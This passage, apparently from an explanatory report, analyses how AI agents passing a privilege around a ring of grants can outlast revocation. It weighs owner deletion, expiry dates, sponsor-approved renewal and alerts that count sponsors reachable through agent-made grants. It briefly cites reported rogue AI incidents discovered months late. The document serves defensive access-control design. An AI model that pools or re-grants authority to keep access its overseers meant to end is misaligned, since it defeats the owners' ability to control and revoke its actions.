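Only A₁ loses access. O can then revoke the replacement grant, since A₂ still has the grant from S₂. The global version would be a poor choice here because, in the program Cramer and colleagues wrote, it would spread from A₁ to A₂ and on around the ring until all five agents had lost the privilege.

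Letting the owner delete any grant would be simpler, and O could then remove A₁ with two deletions. O would also have to block A₁ from receiving the privilege again, because A₅ could otherwise repeat its grant immediately. Many AI agent designs lack even such basic controls. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found few that let users edit or revoke permissions they had already given.

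The owner's right to delete does not reduce redundancy until O uses it. After that, grantors know that O can cancel their decisions one at a time, and a backup meant to survive a mistake by any one person no longer survives a mistake by O. Anyone who stole O's account would have the same power. These drawbacks seem acceptable for AI agents, whose access an organisation may need to end quickly.

All these methods rely on someone noticing that an agent should lose its access, which can take a long time. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

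Expiry dates remove the agents' privilege even if nobody notices a problem. Choi and colleagues' software accepts a new grant only if the grant supporting it is valid for at least as long, so the ring can't outlast the sponsors' grants. If all five sponsors forget about their agents, the agents lose the privilege when those grants expire, instead of keeping it.

However, expiry doesn't undo the pooling. If S₅ renews its grant to A₅ for good reasons, A₅ can renew its grant to A₁, and the authority can pass around the ring again. An organisation could prevent this by requiring each agent's own sponsor to approve its renewal.

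Shorter-lived grants also reduce what an agent can do after its authority is revoked but before the revocation reaches every service. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the number of such actions by multiplying the agent's rate of actions by the sum of the grant's lifetime and the delay in passing on the revocation. If an agent takes ten actions a minute, its grant lasts 15 minutes and the delay is one minute, it could take 160 actions on authority it no longer has. Zhu and Wang add that a credential may have produced another before it expired, and the new one can outlast it.

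People notice when a grant they use every day expires, but a legitimate backup can expire without anyone realising until the main grant fails.

Alerts leave all existing grants in place. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) discusses requiring fresh authorisation when an agent's capabilities change significantly, because an agent that installs new tools or creates unlisted sub-agents may no longer match what its user approved. The same requirement could apply when the number of an agent's grantors increases.

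The obvious quantity to watch is the number of chains that share no grant, but it misses most of the danger. It rises only from one to two for each agent in the ring, exactly as it would with a single ordinary backup. An alert should instead count the sponsors whose support can reach an agent through grants made by other agents. A system can find them by searching backwards from the agent:

| Grant just made | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₄ | A₅ |
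|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A₁→A₂ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A₂→A₃ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A₃→A₄ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| A₄→A₅ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| A₅→A₁ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An alert set at three sponsors would go off at the ring's second grant, well before the circle closed. It would also catch the chain that a ban on circles allows. An alert set at two would raise many more false alarms, since it would go off whenever two coordinators with different sponsors shared a specialist. The main drawback is the time people spend reviewing ordinary sharing, and if they get into the habit of deleting whatever triggers an alert, they will delete useful backups too.
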